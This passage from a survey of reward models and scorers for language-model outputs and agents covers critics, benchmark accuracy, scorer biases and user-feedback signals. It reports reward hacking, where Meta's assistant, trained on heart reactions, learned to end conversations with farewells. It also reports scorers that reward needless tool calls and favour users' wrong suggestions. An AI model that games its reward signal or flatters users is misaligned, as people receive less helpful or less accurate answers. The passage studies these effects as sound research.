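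Other early-stopping methods don't use a separate scorer. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the agent's internal activations, starting with the first round of interaction. The system sets its cut-offs so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, passes every check. In *BAGEN* (2026), a run stops when the agent predicts that it can't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a failed task matters to the user. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that search for information over many steps and found that the model's uncertainty partway through was a poor predictor of failure, since these agents often abandon one line of search for another. Letting the agent finish and then retrying low-confidence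 answers worked better than intervening during the run.

### Advice instead of a verdict

Stopping a run discards any good work in it. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* leave the agent running and give it written advice after every 5 or 10 steps. Each critic checks the record of the run for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the problem, judges whether the run is on track, and adds a sentence or two of general guidance. Critics are instructed not to suggest code or commands, on the reasoning that a small critic would write worse code than the larger agent.

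The critics have 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 training tasks. The smaller one was then trained further on pairs of its own critiques, where Opus had picked the better of each pair for correctness and clarity. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of six agents solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
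|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The better of the two trained critics raised success by 5.6 to 16.0 points. These gains are slightly inflated because each is the better of two results, one with advice every 5 steps and one with advice every 10.

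All six agents were weak, and some failed in basic ways. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs, and the critic's instructions include a reminder to submit once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps. The untrained critic, which had the same reminder, produced about half of GLM's improvement. The trained critic added between 4.2 and 18.0 points over an untrained critic of the same size across the six agents, so the advice itself also mattered. The critic may not help a strong agent as much. The Claude models in the OpenHands study already solved about 73% of these tasks on average, and they may rarely make the mistakes that a 4-billion-parameter critic can detect.

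The advice can save money. Qwen3-Next-80B cost $0.08 per task alone and $0.03 with the 8-billion-parameter critic, because it finished in fewer steps. With Opus as the critic, it cost $0.17 per task but solved 38.2% of tasks.

Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of tasks when Opus, as the critic, could give detailed instructions, compared with 26.8% when Opus gave only general guidance. But with detailed instructions, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code directly from Opus in 23 of the 50 tasks examined, compared with one in 50 under general guidance. When the agent copies this much, the operator might do better to give Opus the task.

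### Reusing an ordinary reward model

The OpenHands critic, SWE-RM, SWE-Critix and the advising critics were built specifically for coding runs, and early reward uses a general model with tailored instructions. None of the systems described so far applies a reward model trained on chat answers to an agent.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on 1,171 pairs of records from agents that use tools for tasks such as planning, with little or no coding. Both agents in a pair had the same request and the same tools, and the scorer had to pick the better record. A panel of language models labeled the pairs, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed well with each other.

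The best reused reward model, Inf-ORM with 70 billion parameters, was right on 69.2% of pairs, averaged over seven categories. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking for chat answers, scored 65.9%. A third model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing. The best general language model used as a judge scored 70.0%, about the same as Inf-ORM.

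The best reward model was about as accurate as the best language-model judge at assessing how agents recovered from tool failures, at 75.4% against 74.9%. All the reward models scored between 49% and 59% at assessing whether an agent had properly refused an unsafe request. Both kinds of scorer were less accurate on long records, and several fell below chance beyond 32,000 tokens. They also tended to give higher scores to agents that made needless tool calls, which an agent trained on such scores could learn to exploit.

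The results don't rule out reusing existing reward models for short records, but they favour a scorer built specifically for agents. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) similarly found that larger models were better at scoring single steps of tool-using agents but still needed specialised training.

*WebOperator* (2025) uses a process reward model to compare a web agent's candidate actions before the agent executes one. The system turns the user's request into a checklist of sub-goals, and the model scores each action by how much it would contribute to them. Scoring in advance matters more on the web than in a code sandbox, because an agent can revert a file but may not be able to cancel an order.

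### When tests are available

For code, a system can often run tests instead of using a scorer, and good tests are far more informative. When Yao and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to choose among eight finished runs, they solved 76.2% of tasks with Nemotron and 78.6% with Qwen. The best scorer of finished runs achieved 27% and 35% of the possible gain over random choice, respectively. Early reward, helped by its search, achieved about half of the possible gain.

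A live system doesn't have those tests, though. The benchmark's tests come from fixes that people had already written, and a user who reports a new bug usually has no test for it. The project's existing tests can show that the agent broke something, but they may all pass while the bug remains. The agent can write its own test, but if it has misunderstood the request, its test is likely to contain the same mistake.

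Tests also leave out much of what users care about. A patch can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, or include changes that nobody requested. The OpenHands results fit this, since a critic trained only on test results couldn't predict which code people would keep. Tests and critics therefore work best when tests filter the attempts first and a critic scores those that pass, as in the coding results from Anthropic and All Hands AI. An operator then has to measure the critic's accuracy on passing attempts, where the remaining faults are harder to see.

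## How well do scores agree with people who compare or rate answers?

Most answers from a chat assistant can't be checked by running tests, so researchers usually check a reward model against people. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and count how often the reward model scores that answer higher. Random guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Even a perfect scorer would fall well short of 100%, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

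### How often people agree with each other

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time. They agreed most on law and regulation and least on the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these choices, and its own model reached 65.7%.

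The real ceiling could be higher, because a scorer can always pick the more popular report, which a typical person doesn't. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts prefer the same report. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, but a scorer that always picked the popular report would match an expert 83% of the time. If experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, and the scorer would do no better. So the best possible match with a single expert is between about 71% and 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

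Some agreement figures also make agreement look stronger than it is. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared each pair of AI-generated graphics, and on average 74.1% of them voted with the majority. Five people choosing at random would average 69%, because five votes between two options always produce a majority.

People disagree about factual matters too. Gehrmann cites a large set of human judgements on whether source articles supported their summaries, in which raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

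### Accuracy on users' votes

*DualEval* (June 2026) tested two reward models, one public and one the team's own, on users' votes between two models' answers.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| General | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |

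Across all 891 pairs, the public model agreed with people's choices about 62% of the time and the proprietary one about 75%. The samples are small, so each figure for mathematics could be off by six to eight percentage points. The team also left out ties, which removes many of the pairs that are hardest to judge.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had used a larger set of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. On the harder prompts, the best reward model at the time matched 66.6% of the votes. A rule that always picked the longer answer matched 59.8%, more than several of the reward models did. An accuracy of around 60% on such votes is therefore weak evidence that a scorer measures anything beyond length.

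In both datasets, the two answers came from different models. Best-of-n usually chooses among drafts from one model, and these tend to be more alike. Frick and colleagues tested this case by pairing a right and a wrong answer from the same model, using questions with checkable answers. The best reward model picked the right answer 69% of the time on average, but only 59% on GPQA's hard science questions. The length rule did slightly worse than chance.

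### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is the most widely cited ranking of reward models, and it doesn't use votes. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are real user prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and it succeeds if that answer gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

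| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | 98.4% |
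| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally right | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer should score all seven colours above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 9, "green" scores 4 and "brown" scores 3, the order is correct, but "red" and "green" are 5 points apart despite being equally good, while "green" is only 1 point above the wrong answer. Ordinary pairwise accuracy can't detect this fault, which would distort the choices of soft best-of-n.

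The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 questions in the ties domain count as much as the 495 in the focus domain. Skywork averages 84.1, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as the leader, with the top five models within about 5 points of each other. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that follows a packaged set of evaluation instructions. The smaller domains have so few prompts that each overall score has a standard error of about one point, so this model and Skywork are effectively tied. A larger Qwen3.5 model with the same instructions scored 82.9.

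Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts run-time results. An 8-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other test sets, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer to return. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. This is the best evidence that a benchmark can help an operator choose a reward model for best-of-n. However, the models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark probably predicts run-time results much less well among the top models, whose scores differ by only a few points.

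The 0.87 also mostly reflects correctness. Six of the seven test sets cover mathematics, code, obscure facts, reasoning puzzles and instructions, and their answers can be checked. Only AlpacaEval 2 has open-ended requests, and a language model judges the answers. A scorer could do very well on all seven and still choose answers that users find cold or tedious. Other popular benchmarks also emphasize correctness. JudgeBench, for example, labels its 620 pairs by objective correctness (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly don't test whether a reward model captures the experience of different users.

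### Votes on models trained with each scorer

Frick and colleagues went further than most researchers by asking users to judge language models trained with each reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each chose preferred answers from them. The team then trained nine copies of Llama, one on each set of choices, and put them on Chatbot Arena. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their announcement of the benchmark, reports 12,190 votes on these models and a few others without this training.

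The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted votes on hard prompts, how well its ranking of 20 chatbots correlated with the users' ranking, and the arena rating of the Llama model trained on that reward model's choices. Llama's rating without this training was 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Correlation with users' ranking | Rating of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
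| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (2024) | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

Skywork Gemma (last row) had the lowest accuracy on individual votes but ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as users did. An operator could reasonably use it to compare chatbots, but not to choose between two answers.

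Of the measures that the team tried on the votes, pairwise accuracy best predicted the trained models' ratings. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by roughly its weakest category of prompt. A reward model's agreement with users' ranking of chatbots predicted almost nothing, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. These results come from only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the team tried many measures before finding it. The differences between the trained models were also small, and the best one would beat untrained Llama in about 55% of votes.

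These votes are better evidence about training than about run-time use, because the reward models never scored the answers that users saw. Training combines thousands of choices into one set of weights, so random mistakes on single prompts can largely cancel out, while a consistent bias can spread to every answer. At run time, a mistake on one prompt directly affects the answer that user gets. A more direct test of run-time use would have left Llama unchanged and had each reward model pick one of 16 answers for each user. The best reward model for training may also not be the best for run-time use. When Malik and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 made little difference to the result. The result was worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one in training, even if it had a high benchmark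 score.

### Open-ended questions

Many requests have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 such prompts from real users, for example "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 people's opinions on each of 500 pairs of answers, far more than the usual one to three. They compared the difference between the two answers' scores with the average strength of people's preference.

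| Scorer | Correlation, all 500 pairs | Correlation, the 300 pairs closest in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B (2024) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron, 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| QRM Gemma, 27B | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Predictability of the answer to a language model | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.33 |

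The last row comes from 56 ordinary language models with no reward training. Their scores used only perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Nearly all of them tracked people's preferences better than every reward model except Tulu's.

These correlations are low for best-of-n. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes shifts between prompts, so the figures are roughly comparable to the within-prompt correlation ρ used earlier to calculate the gain from best-of-n. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would raise quality by about 0.44 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.25, and by less than 0.1 at a correlation of 0.05. The reward models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

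Correlations fell among answers of similar quality and where people disagreed. On the most disputed 65% of pairs, the Tulu model's correlation dropped from 0.40 to 0.17. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated on such answers, but some of the drop occurs because the answers differ less in quality. If a scorer's errors are as large as the real differences in quality, the correlation is 0.71. For answers whose real differences are half as large, the same scorer, with errors of the same size, has a correlation of 0.45.

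A mistake also matters less when two answers are about equally good. But an even split among users can mean that half strongly prefer one answer and half the other, and a single score can't serve both groups.

### Individual tastes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of things that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated how well each answer met the user's wishes on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers that addressed the list averaged about 4.9, and those that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

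| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as a judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

The scorers received only the question and the answers, with no information about the user, so they could not identify personal taste. They still beat the 50% guessing rate because the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general. Annotators rated the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.6 for helpfulness, and the chosen ones 4.9 or more. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to an overlap between personal wishes and what most people want. An accuracy of 76% therefore shows how well a scorer can do by judging general quality without knowing the user.

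Adding ten of the user's past questions to the prompt, a kind of input ordinary reward models have never seen in training, lowered their accuracy. When a separate model instead read the history and wrote a short list of what the user probably wanted, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original results. With the user's real list, accuracy was nearly perfect. The main obstacle is therefore working out what a person wants, since a reward model can check an answer against a written list of those wishes.

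Ma and colleagues also had six reward models choose among 16 answers, then compared the resulting ranking of the models with the benchmark's. The rank correlation was 0.26, higher than the 0.09 for two older personalised tests, but with only six models it is indistinguishable from chance.

### Measured biases

A biased scorer raises or lowers scores for something other than quality. To show bias, researchers have to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models this way, including three from Skywork's second generation and an older, smaller one called DeBERTa.

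They also tested a correction that doesn't require retraining. It works on h, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the reward model. To find the part of h that reflects hedging, for example, the team averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without hedging, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. The correction then removes that direction:

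corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far h points along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), a full correction (α = 1) leaves (0, 4). The final layer then calculates the score from the corrected numbers.

**Length.** For school mathematics problems, the team compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words and with a padded version of the correct one of about 480 words. An unbiased scorer should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. DeBERTa preferred it much more often when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and made more mistakes when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently went too far. The correction narrowed the gap in both directions. In best-of-64 on mathematics problems, it cut the average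 correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was evidently a minor cause of wrong choices there.

**Confidence.** The team added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. A system that picks by score will therefore tend to return overconfident answers, a serious problem when the generator is often wrong. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in every model. In a related test, where answers stated low, medium or high confidence, full correction doubled one Skywork model's ability to match confidence to correctness but greatly reduced another's, so an operator has to tune α for each reward model.

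**Agreement with the user.** This test used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leading Skywork model did so in 31%. An attempt to remove this preference for agreement didn't work, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

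**The generating model's style.** Fein and colleagues measured style by calculating how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. Text typical of Qwen, for instance, is more probable under Qwen than under the rest. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, positive or negative. They regard this as a bias that a simple correction is unlikely to fix. However, the test didn't hold quality constant, and text typical of a good model may deserve a higher score. If the bias is real, it matters most for routers and for best-of-n with several generators, because drafts from a single model share much the same style.

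Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed this. Common words scored too high. Models from the same developer produced very different rankings, so switching reward models can change which answers users get. Several models also gave very low scores to the names of groups such as "Black people" and "Jews", possibly because their harmlessness training had linked those words with abuse. One-word answers are unusual, so these effects may be weaker in full paragraphs.

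The corrections for length, hedging and answer position had little effect on general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. But the corrections don't address the agreement bias, which may be the most harmful bias for users with mistaken beliefs.

### LLM judges and older metrics

A general model prompted to judge answers is often about as good as a dedicated reward model. On the hard Chatbot Arena prompts in 2024, GPT-4o predicted 67.7% of votes and a combination of several judges 68.6%, compared with 66.6% for the best reward model. Results for newer systems depend on the test. In *Skill-RM*, the larger Qwen3.5 model, using the paper's evaluation instructions, beat the leading Skywork model on JudgeBench (85.2 to 80.0) but lost to it on RM-Bench (84.2 to 92.8). Judges are less practical when there are many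 answers. Frick and colleagues gave them only pairs because comparing 32 answers at once was too difficult, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

Older metrics can still beat newer models on the narrow tasks they were built for. In Gehrmann's tests, the small translation metric CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations from English into German, as it had on those into Chinese. It picked the better German translation 68% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter model. For translations from German into English, it picked the better one only 59% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

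Gehrmann also compared scorers on whether a source article supported a summary. A model trained on human judgements of this question correlated with raters at 0.59, while the best LLM judge reached 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but each matched the human label only 70% to 74% of the time, so agreement between two judges is poor evidence that either agrees with people. An operator with a narrow task and a few thousand human labels may do better to train a small scorer on them than to use an LLM judge.

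## Do scores predict what real users do?

Annotators and Chatbot Arena voters know they are being asked for their opinion, but most users of a product just want an answer. An operator therefore has to infer their satisfaction from what they click, what they write next and whether they come back. With a coding agent, the operator can also check whether the code it wrote is kept, but a chat usually provides much less evidence.

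### How often users react

Reaction rates are available for several products. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) describes an Amazon chatbot that answers questions from a collection of articles. Chai Research runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and companions. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company. The table also includes Meta's figure for heart reactions.

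| Signal | Product | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Amazon chatbot | 3% to 4% of questions |
| Heart reaction | Meta AI | 0.1% of messages |
| Request for a different reply | Chai | 20% of replies |
| User edits the reply | Chai | 3% of replies |
| Star rating | Chai | 1% of replies |
| Complaint or correction in the next message | WildChat | 17% of follow-ups |
| Clear approval in the next message | WildChat | 1% of follow-ups |
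| Satisfaction rating | Customer support | 6% of conversations |

The more common signals tend to be harder to interpret. A user who asks Chai for a different reply may dislike the first one or may just want to see another way the story could go. Most WildChat follow-ups express no opinion and are usually just new requests.

Users who leave ratings aren't typical, and the bias can go either way. In March, 85% of the ratings on Amazon's chatbot were thumbs down. On Chai, 84% of star ratings were four stars, the maximum. In the customer-support study, GPT-4.1 estimated customer satisfaction from the text of every conversation. The average was 3.62 out of 5 for conversations with a customer rating but 2.91 for all conversations, which suggests that satisfied customers were more likely to leave a rating. But the lower figure is a model's estimate, and part of the gap could come from how the model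 scores short, businesslike chats.

Satisfaction rates estimated from thumbs up and thumbs down depend heavily on which users click. In Amazon's March data, users asked 6,616 questions and left 31 thumbs up and 181 thumbs down. Those counts fit exactly with 15% of answers pleasing the user if pleased and displeased users were equally likely to click, and with 80% if displeased users were about 23 times as likely to click.

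*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem and narrows the range with rough prior estimates of how often users click thumbs-up and thumbs-down. On simulated feedback, its method estimated overall quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value. That would be enough to rule out the 15% or the 80%, but not to detect a small improvement from one version to the next.

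### Predicting thumbs on Amazon's chatbot

Zhao and colleagues tried to estimate the missing ratings. An LLM judge, not a reward model, gave every answer six scores between 0 and 1, including how fully the answer covered the question and whether the articles supported it. The team used the rated answers to fit a formula that predicts a user's rating from the six scores, then applied it to the unrated answers too. Economists call this a surrogate index.

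They used the formula to evaluate an update to the chatbot, which included extra articles on one common theme. The table compares the change in users' actual ratings with the change the formula predicted.

| Questions | Change in actual ratings | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Theme with extra articles | −0.362 (200 ratings) | −0.029 (1,264 answers) |
| All themes | +0.164 (134 ratings) | −0.059 (3,302 answers) |

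On the theme with extra articles, both methods showed a fall in satisfaction, but the predicted fall was less than a tenth as large. Across all themes, one method showed a rise in satisfaction and the other a fall.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small, unrepresentative group of users who leave ratings, and they trust the prediction more. But the formula was fitted to ratings from that same group, so it can adjust for which kinds of answers people rate, but not for a difference in taste between people who rate and people who don't. The disagreement could also mean that the six scores don't capture something users liked about the update. The rise in actual ratings is doubtful too, because it comes from a subsample of 134 ratings. Among all ratings, the share of thumbs up fell slightly, from 17% in February to 15% in March.

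The paper doesn't report how often the formula predicts an individual rating correctly, so it provides no evidence that a system could use the scores to withhold individual answers. The team also forecast a small gain of 0.029 from a later version of the chatbot but reported no live ratings to check the forecast.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's classifier is better tested. Han and colleagues trained it on a million answers from Meta's assistant, each labelled by whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%.

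Users normally see only one answer to each prompt, so data from real use contains no preference pairs. In a side experiment on public data, the team found that training on single answers labelled good or bad, instead of on pairs, lowered accuracy at picking the better of two answers by only about 3%.

To test whether the classifier could forecast live behaviour, the team had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tried each version on users. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high. Meta could reasonably use the average score to stop a release that would reduce hearts.

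The 0.95 correlation is across model versions, so it is weak evidence about single answers. A scorer that ignored the content of each answer and always returned the average score for the version that wrote it would have the same correlation. But it would give every draft from one version the same score, so best-of-n would be choosing at random.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, shows the same contrast in real ratings. Across 776 conversations, users' ratings of how well an assistant understood them correlated at 0.67 with their overall satisfaction. When the ratings were averaged for each of the seven models, the correlation was 0.95.

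Han and colleagues also tested the classifier on single answers, and it predicted hearts with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. That is strong, but hearts are so rare that most high-scoring answers still don't get one. If the scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of messages would contain about a fifth of all hearts, but only about 2% of those messages would receive one. Users who don't give a heart also aren't necessarily unhappy.

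The AUC also compares answers from different conversations, so some of it probably comes from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts. The study doesn't report whether the classifier can pick which of several answers to one message would get the heart, which is what best-of-n requires. The team also found the classifier poor at telling true answers from false ones and considered it useful mainly for tone.

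Hearts were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs up or thumbs down. A ten-point rise in hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying active, while the same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but it doesn't show that increasing hearts would make people return, because people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back.

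### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
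|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The classifier's forecasts were reasonably accurate. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, both within the statistical uncertainty of the live results. But a 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The other messages provide no direct evidence that users were more satisfied.

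Helpfulness fell by 0.25 points, which is more informative than the 16% loss Han and colleagues report, because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model. If every answer lost that much, annotators would prefer the answer from the version without heart training about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not drastic loss.

The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. The version with the highest weight exploited this with replies such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

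A system that chose drafts by this score at run time would face a similar problem, because a warm farewell could outscore a more helpful draft. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is also high. An operator could apply the same rule to best-of-n by first removing drafts with low helpfulness scores. The live tests measured hearts rather than retention, so they don't show whether the more affectionate versions brought people back.

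### Longer conversations on Chai

Chai measured retention and tested a reward model at run time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The chatbot normally wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked which one the user saw. Most of the reward models were versions of GPT-2, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters.

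The reward models learned from user behavior. A reply counted as good in one kind of training data if the user kept talking afterwards, and in another if the user didn't ask for a different reply. Chai then randomly assigned users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the reward model's effect.

With the best settings, the average conversation became up to 70% longer. More training data and more drafts both lengthened conversations, and using 16 drafts made them about 14% longer than using four. But when the team deliberately delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. The benefit of extra drafts is therefore best measured with their real delay included.

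A separate test followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract says that the 70% increase in conversation length translates to a retention gain of more than 30%, but the two figures come from different tests. In the 30-day test, the reward model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the one that lengthened them most had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the exact order could change, but conversation length was clearly a poor guide to which reward model would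 bring the most people back.

Chai also trained reward models on star ratings. Models that learned to avoid the rare replies rated one or two stars made conversations 9% to 10% longer, whereas one that learned to pick four-star replies had almost no effect. Four stars was the usual rating, so it may not have distinguished especially good replies from ordinary ones.

### Does a longer conversation mean a happier user?

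Whether scores predict what real users do depends on why people use the product. Somebody fixing a printer wants the conversation to end, while somebody writing a story with a fictional character may want it to continue.

Users tend to rate longer conversations with assistants lower. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) analysed about 2,100 conversations that users had rated for satisfaction on a five-point scale. After adjustment for differences between users, ratings were about 0.08 points lower for each additional turn. Ratings were also lower when the assistant repeated itself. Users were sensitive to drift from their goal when troubleshooting, but could be satisfied with a longer, less direct exchange when brainstorming.

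Users can also value a successful conversation less when it takes longer. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compared ways of ranking such systems. Reward divided by dialogue length matched users' reported satisfaction best, with a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the plain success rate.

For a companion app like Chai, a long conversation is better evidence of enjoyment, but it could also reflect habit or dependence, and so could return visits. To tell the difference, an operator has to ask users. The MIT Media Lab did this in a four-week trial with OpenAI that measured loneliness and emotional dependence among nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users.

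The Meta and Chai results also show how much the choice of signal matters. Both companies wanted a more engaging chatbot, but training on hearts led Meta's assistant to end conversations, while selecting replies by whether users kept talking made Chai's conversations longer.

### Learning from the next message

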